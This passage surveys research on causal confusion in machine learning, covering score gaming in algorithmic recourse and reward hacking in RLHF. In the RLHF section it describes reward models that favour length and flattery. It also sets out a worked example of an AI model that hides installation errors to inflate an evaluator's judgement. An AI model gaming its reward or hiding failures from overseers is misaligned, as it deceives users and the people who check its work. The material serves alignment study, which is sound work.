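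Few researchers run tests like these. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning research does not consider hidden confounders. The tests use games and small simulations, so they are indirect evidence about agents built on large language models.

### Scale and experience

Some argue that large models will remain causally confused however large they become, because they learn mostly from fixed collections of data. Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, but the data record only clothes and purchases. In a sunny town, 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream, and in a cloudy one, 30% do. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, with nothing to distinguish them, will predict 60%, which is wrong in both. Data from more towns would change the average but still not identify which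 towns are sunny. If somebody used the model to increase ice cream sales, its predictions might lead them to hand out shorts, even though sunshine causes the purchases.

Some evidence suggests that scale helps. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, built a small version of the brake-light problem and found that networks with more layers learned faster to brake for the obstacle instead of the light. They then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing video games. To test whether a model was responding to the screen or just continuing its earlier actions, they replaced some images with images from other scenes and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger models relied more on the images, and so did models trained on more data, except when there was very little data.

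Yue and colleagues conclude that scaling up may be a practical answer to causal confusion in this kind of learning. But the true cause, the obstacle, was visible in their experiments. The brake light is still off when an obstacle first appears and still on just after it has gone. More data contains more of these moments, which separate the cause from the symptom. If the images did not show the obstacle, the model would have no such moments to learn from. The measure of reliance on the images also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit, so a higher score does not always go with better predictions.

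A large model may be able to infer a hidden variable from other clues. Somebody who mentions shorts may also mention sunglasses, and a model that has read enough can guess that the sun is out. It can also read about causes directly, just as people learn most of what they know about medicine from books rather than from running trials. The asthma rule looked wrong to doctors because they had learned about causes this way. But a model that learns from text also learns the mistakes in it. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a model trained on what doctors believed would probably have recommended suppressing premature beats.

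The stronger reply to the argument is that a system can act and observe the results. This worked within tens of episodes for de Haan and colleagues. It also worked with A2C but failed with DQN, where the dog pressed the button, got wet and kept pressing. Experience corrects the error only if the system can connect each reward to the action that produced it. Further training on new recordings is no substitute for acting, because the system may just learn the correlations in them.

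Experience can also be too dangerous to gather. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. A hospital's system could learn by trial and error how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma only if the hospital sent some of these patients home.

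## Changing a prediction without changing the condition

The pneumonia models would have done harm only if a hospital had acted on their predictions. Predictions can also go wrong because the people they describe respond to them. When organisations use a model's score to decide who gets a loan, a job or entry to a building, people have a reason to raise their score, and some ways of raising it don't affect the condition it is meant to predict.

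### Why an accurate predictor uses symptoms

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model predicts that they are not infected. An appendix works through the case with three yes-or-no variables:

vaccinated → free of Covid → free of symptoms

The numbers are invented. Half the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, while 91% of unvaccinated visitors have it. In 95% of cases, the presence or absence of symptoms matches whether the visitor is infected.

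A hospital that looked only at vaccination would classify 91% of visitors correctly, and one that looked only at symptoms would classify 95% correctly. Symptoms predict infection better even though they are an effect of it. Prediction requires only P(Y | x), the probability of the condition Y given a person's features x. That probability depends on how strongly the features and the condition are associated, not on which causes which.

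König and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 simulated visitors. Its coefficients give these probabilities of being free of Covid:

| | No symptoms | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 99% | 35% |
| Unvaccinated | 69% | 1% |

The hospital admits anyone whose probability is above 50%, which in practice means everyone without symptoms. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its coefficients and its description of who gets in make the intended direction clear.) A visitor the hospital turns away could get vaccinated, at a cost of 0.5, or take cough drops, which always suppress the symptoms, at a lower cost of 0.1.

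Only 5% of the visitors with symptoms are free of Covid. If every visitor with symptoms takes cough drops, the hospital lets them all in, and the model's accuracy for this group falls from 95% to 5%. The model was well made, but it learned to link having no symptoms with being free of Covid when nobody was suppressing symptoms.

### Advice that has to change the condition

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. König and colleagues distinguish *acceptance*, where the model's prediction becomes favourable, from *improvement*, where the condition itself becomes favourable. *Gaming* is acceptance without improvement.

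The paper compares its method with two older ones. A *counterfactual explanation* finds the smallest change in a person's features that would reverse the prediction. *Causal recourse* also accounts for how changing one feature affects the others, such as how a new job might affect someone's savings. Both aim only for a favourable prediction, so both would recommend cough drops, which change the prediction without treating the illness.

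Improvement-focused recourse instead looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies:

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here x describes the person before the action, Y = 1 is the favourable condition after the action, and γ is the confidence that the person or the hospital asks for. The model's prediction does not appear in the formula.

For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the calculation has three steps. The first is to infer what nobody can observe about this visitor. Given the symptoms and the lack of vaccination, the visitor is infected with a probability of 99.5%, and is therefore almost certainly not one of the exceptions whose infection status goes against their vaccination status. The second is to set vaccination to "yes" in the causal model. The third is to recalculate Y, which gives a 99.5% probability of being free of Covid. The same calculation for cough drops gives 0.5%, exactly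 what it was before. (The example ignores time. A vaccine does not cure a current infection, so the advice makes sense only for a later visit.)

This version needs a full structural causal model, while a second version needs only the causal graph and data. The second version estimates the effect of an action among people who share the features that the action can't change. The hospital records no such feature, so the estimate for vaccination is 91% for everyone. If the hospital recorded postcodes, each postcode would have its own estimate.

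Both versions recommend only actions on causes of Y, because the formula penalises every action and an action that affects no cause of Y can't make Y more likely.

People who improve also want the hospital to let them in. König and colleagues prove that if people change only causes of Y, and no hidden variable confounds the relationships, then the best predictor from the old data stays accurate. If the hospital admits people whose score is above t, the chance of acceptance in the second version is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t), where γ is the confidence. With a confidence of 95% and a threshold of 50%, that chance is at least 90%. For vaccination in the hospital example, the guaranteed chance is 82% and the true chance is about 87%. In the first version, the same guarantee requires a special predictor that also accounts for what the person was like before.

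Some people want to contest a model's decision rather than improve their condition. König and colleagues describe a person whom a model keeps out of an event because of a spurious association with their country of origin. This person needs to know what information the model used, which advice to get vaccinated would hide. König and colleagues therefore suggest explaining the model separately from the advice on improvement, and guaranteeing acceptance only to people who follow that advice.

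### How often the older methods led to gaming

König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people on each. Two were small abstract examples with three features. In one, all three features caused the target, and in the other, one was an effect of it. The third covered programming skill, which was caused by experience and a degree and reflected in activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The fourth was modelled on a real Covid screening tool and included vaccination, population density and symptoms such as fever. Because the researchers had written the equations behind the data, they could calculate what would happen to each person who followed the advice.

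The table gives results for the versions that use a full causal model, with the required confidence set to 95%. Counterfactual explanations have no confidence setting. The last two columns show how often other models, trained on the same original data, also accepted people who had followed the advice.

| Dataset | Improved: counterfactual explanations | Improved: causal recourse | Improved: improvement-focused | Other models accept: causal recourse | Other models accept: improvement-focused |
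|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 49% | 95% | 67% | 99% |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 23% | 96% | 73% | 98% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% | 66% | 98% |
| Covid | 0% | 0% | 95% | 99% | 95% |

The original model accepted almost everyone who followed advice from either older method. In the programming and Covid datasets, almost none of them had improved. The paper describes improvement as close to zero wherever gaming was possible and worthwhile, but its tables show improvement rates between 17% and 25% in the three-feature dataset with an effect.

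Even when every feature was a cause, which made gaming impossible, fewer than half of the people improved. The older methods stop once a person's score passes the threshold, and a score just above 50% means roughly an even chance of the good outcome.

The zeros depend partly on costs that the researchers chose. In the programming dataset, they set the cost of a unit of experience or education at 5 and the cost of an extra commit (a saved change to a program's code) at 0.0001. The average cost of following causal recourse was 0.11, against 11.23 for improvement. With these costs, any method that optimises only for acceptance will recommend more commits. The experiment shows what happens when gaming is easy, but it can't show how often that is the case in real life.

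König and colleagues also argue that gaming is a poor strategy because it may not work on a new model. The results support this for three datasets but not for Covid, where 91% to 100% of people who followed the older advice were still accepted. There is no reason to expect new models to rely less on symptoms if they are trained on the same old data. Their training data would need to include people who had suppressed their symptoms.

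Improvement-focused advice also sometimes fell short of its target confidence. In the Covid dataset, the version that uses only the graph achieved 61% when the target was 75%, and 90% when it was 95%. Its estimates are averages over groups that include people the model had already accepted, and the people who need advice may do worse than average.

### Incentives and the direction of the arrows

A designer could change the rule instead of the advice, so that people have to improve to get a better score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that doing this reliably requires solving a causal inference problem.

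They imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and add to. Perhaps skilled programmers contribute more, or perhaps contributing makes people more skilled. The same records could fit either explanation, but rewarding contributions makes applicants more skilled only in the second case.

Miller and colleagues measure the improvement a rule f produces as the average value of Y after people respond to f, minus its average value before. They say that f gives an incentive to improve if this difference is positive, and an incentive to game otherwise.

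The paper's main proof assumes a procedure for designing good incentives. Given data on some variables and the cost of changing each one, the procedure returns a rule that produces improvement, or reports that none exists. Suppose we know that variables A and B are directly linked but not which causes which. We use the procedure to look for a rule that improves B, making A free to change and everything else too expensive to be worth changing. If A causes B, a suitable rule exists and the procedure must find it. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the procedure must report that no rule exists. We can therefore work out from the result which variable is the cause. Repeating this for every link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, which generally can't be determined from observational data alone.

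The proof assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average value of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for a broad class of models, but not all.

The result concerns a procedure that works for any target and any costs. A company designing a single rule needs to know only the effects of the few things applicants might change, and it could also choose a good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues say their results are "not hardness results per se", but they conclude that designers who don't reason about causes are unlikely to succeed. They cite research on failed incentive schemes, including evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality did not make them more productive.

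A good rule doesn't have to use only causes. In one of their examples, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing them separately, people who want a higher Z will also raise X, and Y will rise with it. Suppose X is practice, Y is skill and Z is contributions. Under one set of assumptions about effort that fits the example, people respond by raising contributions by 1 and practice by 0.5, so skill rises by 0.5. If practice instead made it harder to find time for contributions, the same rule would lower skill. Whether a symptom is safe to reward therefore depends on how much effort the changes take, as well as on the causal graph.

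### Accuracy against improvement

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, show that the most accurate rule may not be the one that helps people most. In their example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but it can't see how defensively they drive. Of these, only the licence and defensive driving reduce accidents. Minivan drivers are often parents and tend to drive defensively.

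Each of the three features is useful for a different purpose:

- Minivans help the insurer predict accidents, but buying one to get a discount doesn't make anybody a safer driver.
- Owning a car does not itself reduce accidents. But in the example, people who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it, so rewarding ownership makes the roads safer.
- A motorcycle licence does reduce accidents, because riders understand how other riders behave. But learning to ride also makes people more reckless, and this outweighs the benefit.

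In the example's units, buying a car improves safety by 2. Learning to ride a motorcycle directly improves safety by 1, but it also increases recklessness, which reduces safety by 2, for a net loss of 1. The rule that produces the safest drivers therefore rewards car ownership and penalises motorcycle licences, although the licence is the only visible feature that directly makes people safer. Restricting a score to true causes would give the wrong answer here, because learning to ride changes a hidden cause, recklessness, as well as the visible one.

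In this linear model, the conflict would disappear if the insurer could see every feature that affects accidents. A single rule that weights each feature by its true effect would then be the most accurate, produce the safest drivers and describe the causes correctly. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2023) finds a further conflict when several organisations, such as universities, compete for the same candidates. The best selection rule must then balance choosing the strongest candidates against encouraging candidates to improve.

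The accuracy a designer gives up depends on whether people respond. Shavit and colleagues split a rule's prediction error into its error on people before they respond and its error in predicting the effects of their responses. The second part matters more as more people respond.

In the hospital example, the rule based on symptoms is 95% accurate until visitors respond. If everyone it turns away then takes cough drops, the hospital admits everybody, and half of them are infected. A rule based only on vaccination starts lower, at 91%. If everyone it turns away gets vaccinated and comes back later, the rule is still 91% accurate, and only 9% of visitors are infected.

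König and colleagues prefer to keep the accurate predictor and change only the advice. This avoids losing accuracy and may work for people who rely on the advice. But a visitor who works out that the hospital looks at symptoms can still take cough drops to change the prediction. A program that searches for whatever raises a score would find the same shortcut, and better advice would not stop it.

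### Retraining after people respond

Organisations often retrain their models, and the new data include people who responded to the old model. In the hospital example, König and colleagues refitted their model to data on 2,000 visitors from before people responded to it and 2,000 from after. The new model relied less on symptoms and rejected everyone who was unvaccinated. Visitors who had taken cough drops now got in only if they were already vaccinated, as about 13% were.

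Retraining corrected the mistake, but only because the hospital learned who was really infected. It also came too late for visitors who had followed the old advice.

Repeated retraining also does not always settle on one rule. Suppose new visitors arrive each month and the hospital refits its model only to the latest month's data. After a month in which visitors use cough drops to hide their symptoms, only vaccination is informative, so the hospital admits people on that basis. The following month's visitors get vaccinated and have no reason to hide their symptoms. In their data everyone is vaccinated, so symptoms are again the only useful feature, and the hospital returns to its original rule.

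Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) analysed this kind of feedback for linear scores in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. In their model, an organisation publishes a score, and people take the actions that raise it most for the effort involved. Those actions change both their features and their true outcomes through a known causal graph. The organisation then refits the score. A score is *stable* if refitting it to the people who responded to it gives the same score.

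Retraining provably reaches a stable score if people's responses are weak enough. In experiments, this guarantee covered only response strengths below about 0.00000001, but retraining often worked at far greater strengths. With data on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, full retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. With simulated loan applicants, it failed to settle at strengths of 5, 10 and 15, though retraining in small steps still made steady progress. The stronger the responses, the more a stable score outperformed one that ignored them.

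A stable score can leave people no better off. Avasarala and colleagues choose the score that best predicts outcomes after people respond, which can be one that correctly predicts that nobody has improved. They conclude that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game, but their main experiments measure whether retraining settles, how large the prediction errors are and which features people change. Those experiments don't measure the share of people who improve, which König and colleagues measured directly.

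### Assuming the causal graph

All this work depends on causal knowledge, and the obvious objection is that anyone who had that knowledge would not have the problem. König and colleagues accept that causal graphs are rarely available and that unobserved confounders are hard to test for. Avasarala and colleagues also take the graph as given. For the clients in Taiwan, they estimated the strength of each arrow by regression, but they could not confirm from the data that the arrows were right.

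A hidden confounder can cause large errors. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that half of a hospital's visitors are cautious people who avoid crowds, and that nobody records this. Of the cautious visitors, 90% are vaccinated, compared with 10% of the others. The risk of infection is 10% for people who are both cautious and vaccinated, 50% for people who are only one of these, and 90% for people who are neither.

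In the records, 86% of vaccinated visitors are free of Covid. The version of improvement-focused recourse that uses only the graph would therefore estimate that an unvaccinated visitor who gets vaccinated has an 86% chance of being free of Covid. But most unvaccinated visitors are not cautious, and vaccination does not make them so. If they all got vaccinated, only 54% would be free of Covid. Vaccination is a real cause, and the advice to get vaccinated is still good, but the estimate is much too high. The predictor would also overestimate these visitors' chances after they were vaccinated. König and colleagues had already warned in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that unobserved variables can make a predictor unreliable even when people act only on causes.

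The version for individuals requires even more. In the original hospital example, it gave an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms a 99.5% chance of being free of Covid after vaccination. That figure relies on equations that oddly imply that anyone who would stay healthy without the vaccine would be infected if vaccinated. Equations in which the vaccine never causes an infection fit all the same data, including data from a randomised trial, but give the visitor only a 90% chance. No experiment on groups of people could show which figure is right.

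Shavit and colleagues partly answer the objection. In their linear model, an organisation can find the rule that improves true outcomes most by trying different rules and observing the results, even when some features are hidden. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) similarly uses changes in a rule to estimate causal effects. Both approaches need the true outcome, which may take years to appear, and people have to live with the worse rules in the meantime.

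The objection is also stronger in some cases than in others. Everybody knows that cough drops don't cure Covid, so a hospital can rule them out without a complete graph or new data. It is much harder to know whether contributing to open-source projects makes somebody a better programmer, and a company that assumed an answer would be assuming what it needed to find out.

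## When the evaluator sees only the output

In the last section, retraining helped because the hospital eventually learned which visitors were infected. But people who judge a language model's answers often never find out whether the answers were right. They see only the text, so a model trained on their judgements learns to produce text that looks good to them.

### From judgements to a score

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual stages of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model, altered to produce a number instead of text. Finally, the developers use reinforcement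 learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the usual assumption is that:

P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This procedure does not require the reward model to detect quality. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 73% of pairs, and a reward model could detect only which answer was longer. It would fit the data best by scoring the longer answer one point higher every time. It would predict 73% of choices correctly, but a language model trained against it would learn only to write longer answers.

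Real reward models read the whole answer, and so have better clues. But the text may not show whether a claim is true or whether anything was done to check it. Length, layout and a confident tone are always visible. A simple graph shows how length comes to matter:

informativeness → quality → judgement

informativeness → length → judgement

Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so length would help predict people's judgements even if they ignored it. Some people also prefer answers simply because they are long, which is why an arrow runs from length to judgement. A reward model trained on these judgements scores longer answers higher for both reasons.

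During reinforcement learning, the language model controls the length of its own answers. It can add useful information, a cause action that raises quality, length and score. It can also add padding, a symptom action that raises length and score without making the answer more informative.

Reward models seem to give longer answers higher scores in practice. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites Singhal and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between scores and length, and Dubois and colleagues, who found that answers tended to get longer after reinforcement learning.

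Replacing human judges with an AI system makes judgements cheaper but does not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that the reward then inherits the AI judge's biases and blind spots. They call traits such as wordiness and deference "survivor features", which still affect the score after training has reduced many human values to a single number.

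### The overoptimisation experiments

Measuring how true quality changes during this training is expensive because people have to judge a great many answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised language models against the proxies.

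They optimised the proxy score using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The researchers measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score was approximately:

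Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, so it successfully predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

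Larger proxy models and more training data both improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Enlarging the language model itself from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training improved answers for a while, because some of the changes that raised the proxy score also raised the gold score. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) cannot fully explain this improvement. It attributes reward hacking to a failure to distinguish correlation from causation. In its graph, an answer affects surface features and these affect the score, but no path of arrows leads from the answer to the true preference. If the graph were complete, training could not make answers better.

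Gao and colleagues discuss all four kinds of Goodhart failure. As an example of causal Goodhart, they suppose that length is correlated with quality because informativeness causes both. Selecting answers by a score that relies on length would then give longer answers that are no better. They expect this effect to look much like ordinary noise in their experiments. They think extremal Goodhart causes most of the fall in quality, as the answers become unlike any in the proxy's training data.

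The shape of the curve alone can't confirm that explanation. The gold score would level off if padding only added words, but it would fall if padding displaced or buried useful information, so causal Goodhart could also contribute to the decline.

The synthetic set-up also leaves out this section's main problem. The gold model reads the same text as the proxy, so its score can't depend on facts outside the text. If an answer is false but looks right, the gold model may score it highly, and the answer will then count as a success in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture the mismatch between people's labels and what people actually want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's judgements would probably have given that behaviour a high score.

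### Evaluators who see part of what happened

A person may approve a summary because it sounds credible, even though it misses key points. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) uses this example to show how people can reward behaviour they don't want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases mathematically. In its model, the AI system sees everything relevant, but the evaluator sees only part of it, like the doctor who had only the temperature chart.

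The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the sequence of events that seems better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 5 points, a reported failure is worth -1, and a hidden failure is worth -3 because the user finds out later. The assistant can also leave the software alone, which is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log records every success.

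An assistant that reports errors earns 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 on average, and one that hides them earns 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1. But when the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or didn't try to install anything. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, the expected penalty for an empty log is only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Hiding errors then looks worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.2, so RLHF will favour it. In this example, reporting errors looks better only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above one third.

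Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the system makes the evaluator underestimate it less but does worse at the task. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user prefers a short log. If the evaluator tends to take silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce a long log to prove it did the work.

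They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the best-looking behaviour is not the best behaviour, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The main step is short. Let J be the true average value of a way of behaving, and J_obs the average value that the evaluator would estimate. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then:

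J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best behaviour, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since this difference equals overestimates minus underestimates, overestimates must have grown or underestimates must have shrunk.

Lang and colleagues show that developers can't always correct for what the evaluator can't see. Even if developers knew exactly what the evaluator would believe after every observation, different sets of values could produce the same feedback. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Developers therefore can't tell from the evaluator's choices how much worse one kind of success is than the other, and a reward that strongly favours suppressing errors fits the feedback as well as the evaluator's actual values do.

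In four simulated versions of the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A variant that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. The simulations gave this variant an accurate description of the evaluator's beliefs, which would be hard to obtain for real people. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided the feedback is enough to determine those values.

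Another option is to give the evaluator an AI helper that points out mistakes. Ward and colleagues think this may make deception harder, but the system's behaviour still affects its reward through the evaluator's judgement. Misleading the evaluator or the helper would therefore still increase its reward.

### Causal repairs to the reward model

Several recent methods try to make a reward model depend less on surface features. They differ mainly in what their designers must know beforehand.

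Wang, Zhao and colleagues begin with a feature that should not affect the score, such as length. They want *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that an answer's score would stay the same if its length changed and everything else that matters did not. They can't test this directly, because nobody has the same answer at every length. Instead, they sort answers into groups by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between groups. Training minimises:

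prediction error + λ × (differences in scores between groups)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Equal distributions are necessary for invariance but do not guarantee it. Requiring them can also be too strict, because if informative answers really are longer, long answers should score higher on average. A *conditional* version of the method allows for this difference by comparing lengths separately among the answers people preferred and those they rejected.

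To test the method on flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of their training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test questions. The basic version of the method reduced that share to 62.64%, and the conditional version to 19.78%. This is a large improvement, but the researchers knew which phrase to remove because they had added it themselves.

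Tests on biased collections of reviews gave mixed results. One collection of Yelp reviews had a spurious link between mentions of price and the verdict. In reviews that mentioned price, the conditional version raised accuracy from 71% to 99% and almost eliminated the bias. It also reduced bias on film reviews, but average accuracy in reviews that mentioned the biased topic fell from about 74% to 58%. The basic version reached 88% on those same film reviews but reduced bias less.

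A related method, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), produced scores that hardly changed with answer length on mathematical problems, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of answers of different lengths. This result doesn't show whether the scores track quality.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and then to rewrite answers so that one of these qualities gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. This method doesn't require designers to list the misleading features.

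Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to reward length. To prevent this, the researchers also pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so any preference between them could only come from features that should not matter.

The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to about 13% on safety and 7% on reasoning. It also did better than other methods when the reward model had to pick the best of many answers. This test is harder because unusual flaws become more likely as the number of answers grows. The method depends on the language model choosing the right qualities and changing one without changing much else. The language model also works from text, so if it can't detect a false claim,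 the new training pairs won't teach the reward model to detect it.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct a reward model without retraining it. Their reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution. In one example it gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute such mistakes to confounding by features of style, Z, which influence both the reasoning X and the score Y that people give it. Their remedy is the *back-door adjustment*, a standard formula for removing the influence of a measured confounder:

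E[Y | do(X)] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

They score the reasoning as if the style feature were present, score it again as if it were absent, and average the two. Suppose a wrong step scores 0.95 with a reassuring phrase and 0.25 without it, while a correct step scores 0.98 with the phrase and 0.80 without it. If only the wrong step contains the phrase, its unadjusted score is higher, at 0.95 against 0.80. If each case gets equal weight, the adjusted scores are 0.60 for the wrong step and 0.89 for the correct one, so the correct step scores higher.

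To find the style features, the researchers break the reward model's internal activity into many simpler components. They then look for components that are more active in steps people labelled as reward hacking than in normal steps. They report less reward hacking and better accuracy on two sets of mathematical problems.

The adjustment is valid only if these components capture all the confounding. It also treats style as separate from reasoning, although a word such as "therefore" can belong to both. And somebody must already be able to recognise a wrong step, which is feasible in school mathematics but much less so in the cases Lang and colleagues describe.

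### When removing one bias brings out another

A reward model that no longer rewards length may still have no good way to measure quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what an optimiser does next. They trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model that they adjusted to penalise length:

adjusted score = original score − λ × (length in tokens) / 100

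A token is a word or part of a word. The experiment compared λ = 0, which means no penalty, with λ = 4 and λ = 8, and repeated the training four times at each setting. The table compares the results for λ = 0 and λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
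| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty had the intended effect on length, but the model also became more confident, its confidence became less informative, and it got far more factual questions wrong. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so anyone who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the repair had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

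Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, so answers sound more confident. But the rise in confidence was small, and the fall in accuracy was large. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out the facts, in which case the penalty would have caused some of that fall directly, rather than through a shift towards confidence. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

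A length penalty treats a symptom of the reward model's inability to observe quality. This constructed example shows why the penalty may not help. Suppose that raising the score by one point always takes 4 units of effort through better content, 1 through padding and 2 through a more confident tone. The optimiser starts with padding. If the penalty raises the effort for padding above 2 units per point, the optimiser switches to tone, and quality does not improve. It turns to content only when no easier way to raise the score remains. The penalty can also make it harder to raise the score through good content, because useful details take up space.

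The shortcut a model takes next depends on how the features of its answers are related. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a conflict and whom other readers thought were at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the question. Rewarding short answers could therefore encourage flattery, although flattery did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

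Testing the repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers can't rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and the same repair can have four different outcomes, depending on the language model that the developers start from:

- True quality improves, and no other bias changes.
- True quality improves, but another bias changes too.
- The optimiser moves to another bias, and true quality does not improve.
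- The repair removes something useful, and true quality falls.

All four outcomes can give identical results on the fixed collection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. The difference appears only in the new answers the language model writes after training. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to measure both true quality and the other biases in those answers.

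Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published repairs, and none had all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Studies of another 12 reported better quality after optimisation but did not track enough other biases, and studies of the remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality after optimisation.

They also retested a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one collection of questions, but that figure pooled answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of these were more biased towards short answers than they had been towards long ones. In one case, using the adjusted model to choose among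 answers to mathematical problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

This weakens some of the evidence for the causal repairs. RewardBench is a fixed collection, so the gains that Srivastava and colleagues report on it can't show what training against their reward model would do. Their tests on choosing among many answers come closer to showing this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did train with reinforcement learning, but their flattery test counted only the phrase they had planted. The repairs may still be much better than a simple length penalty, since some try to preserve sensitivity to quality. Showing that would require checking for biases the repairs did not target.

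### Passing tests and repairing software

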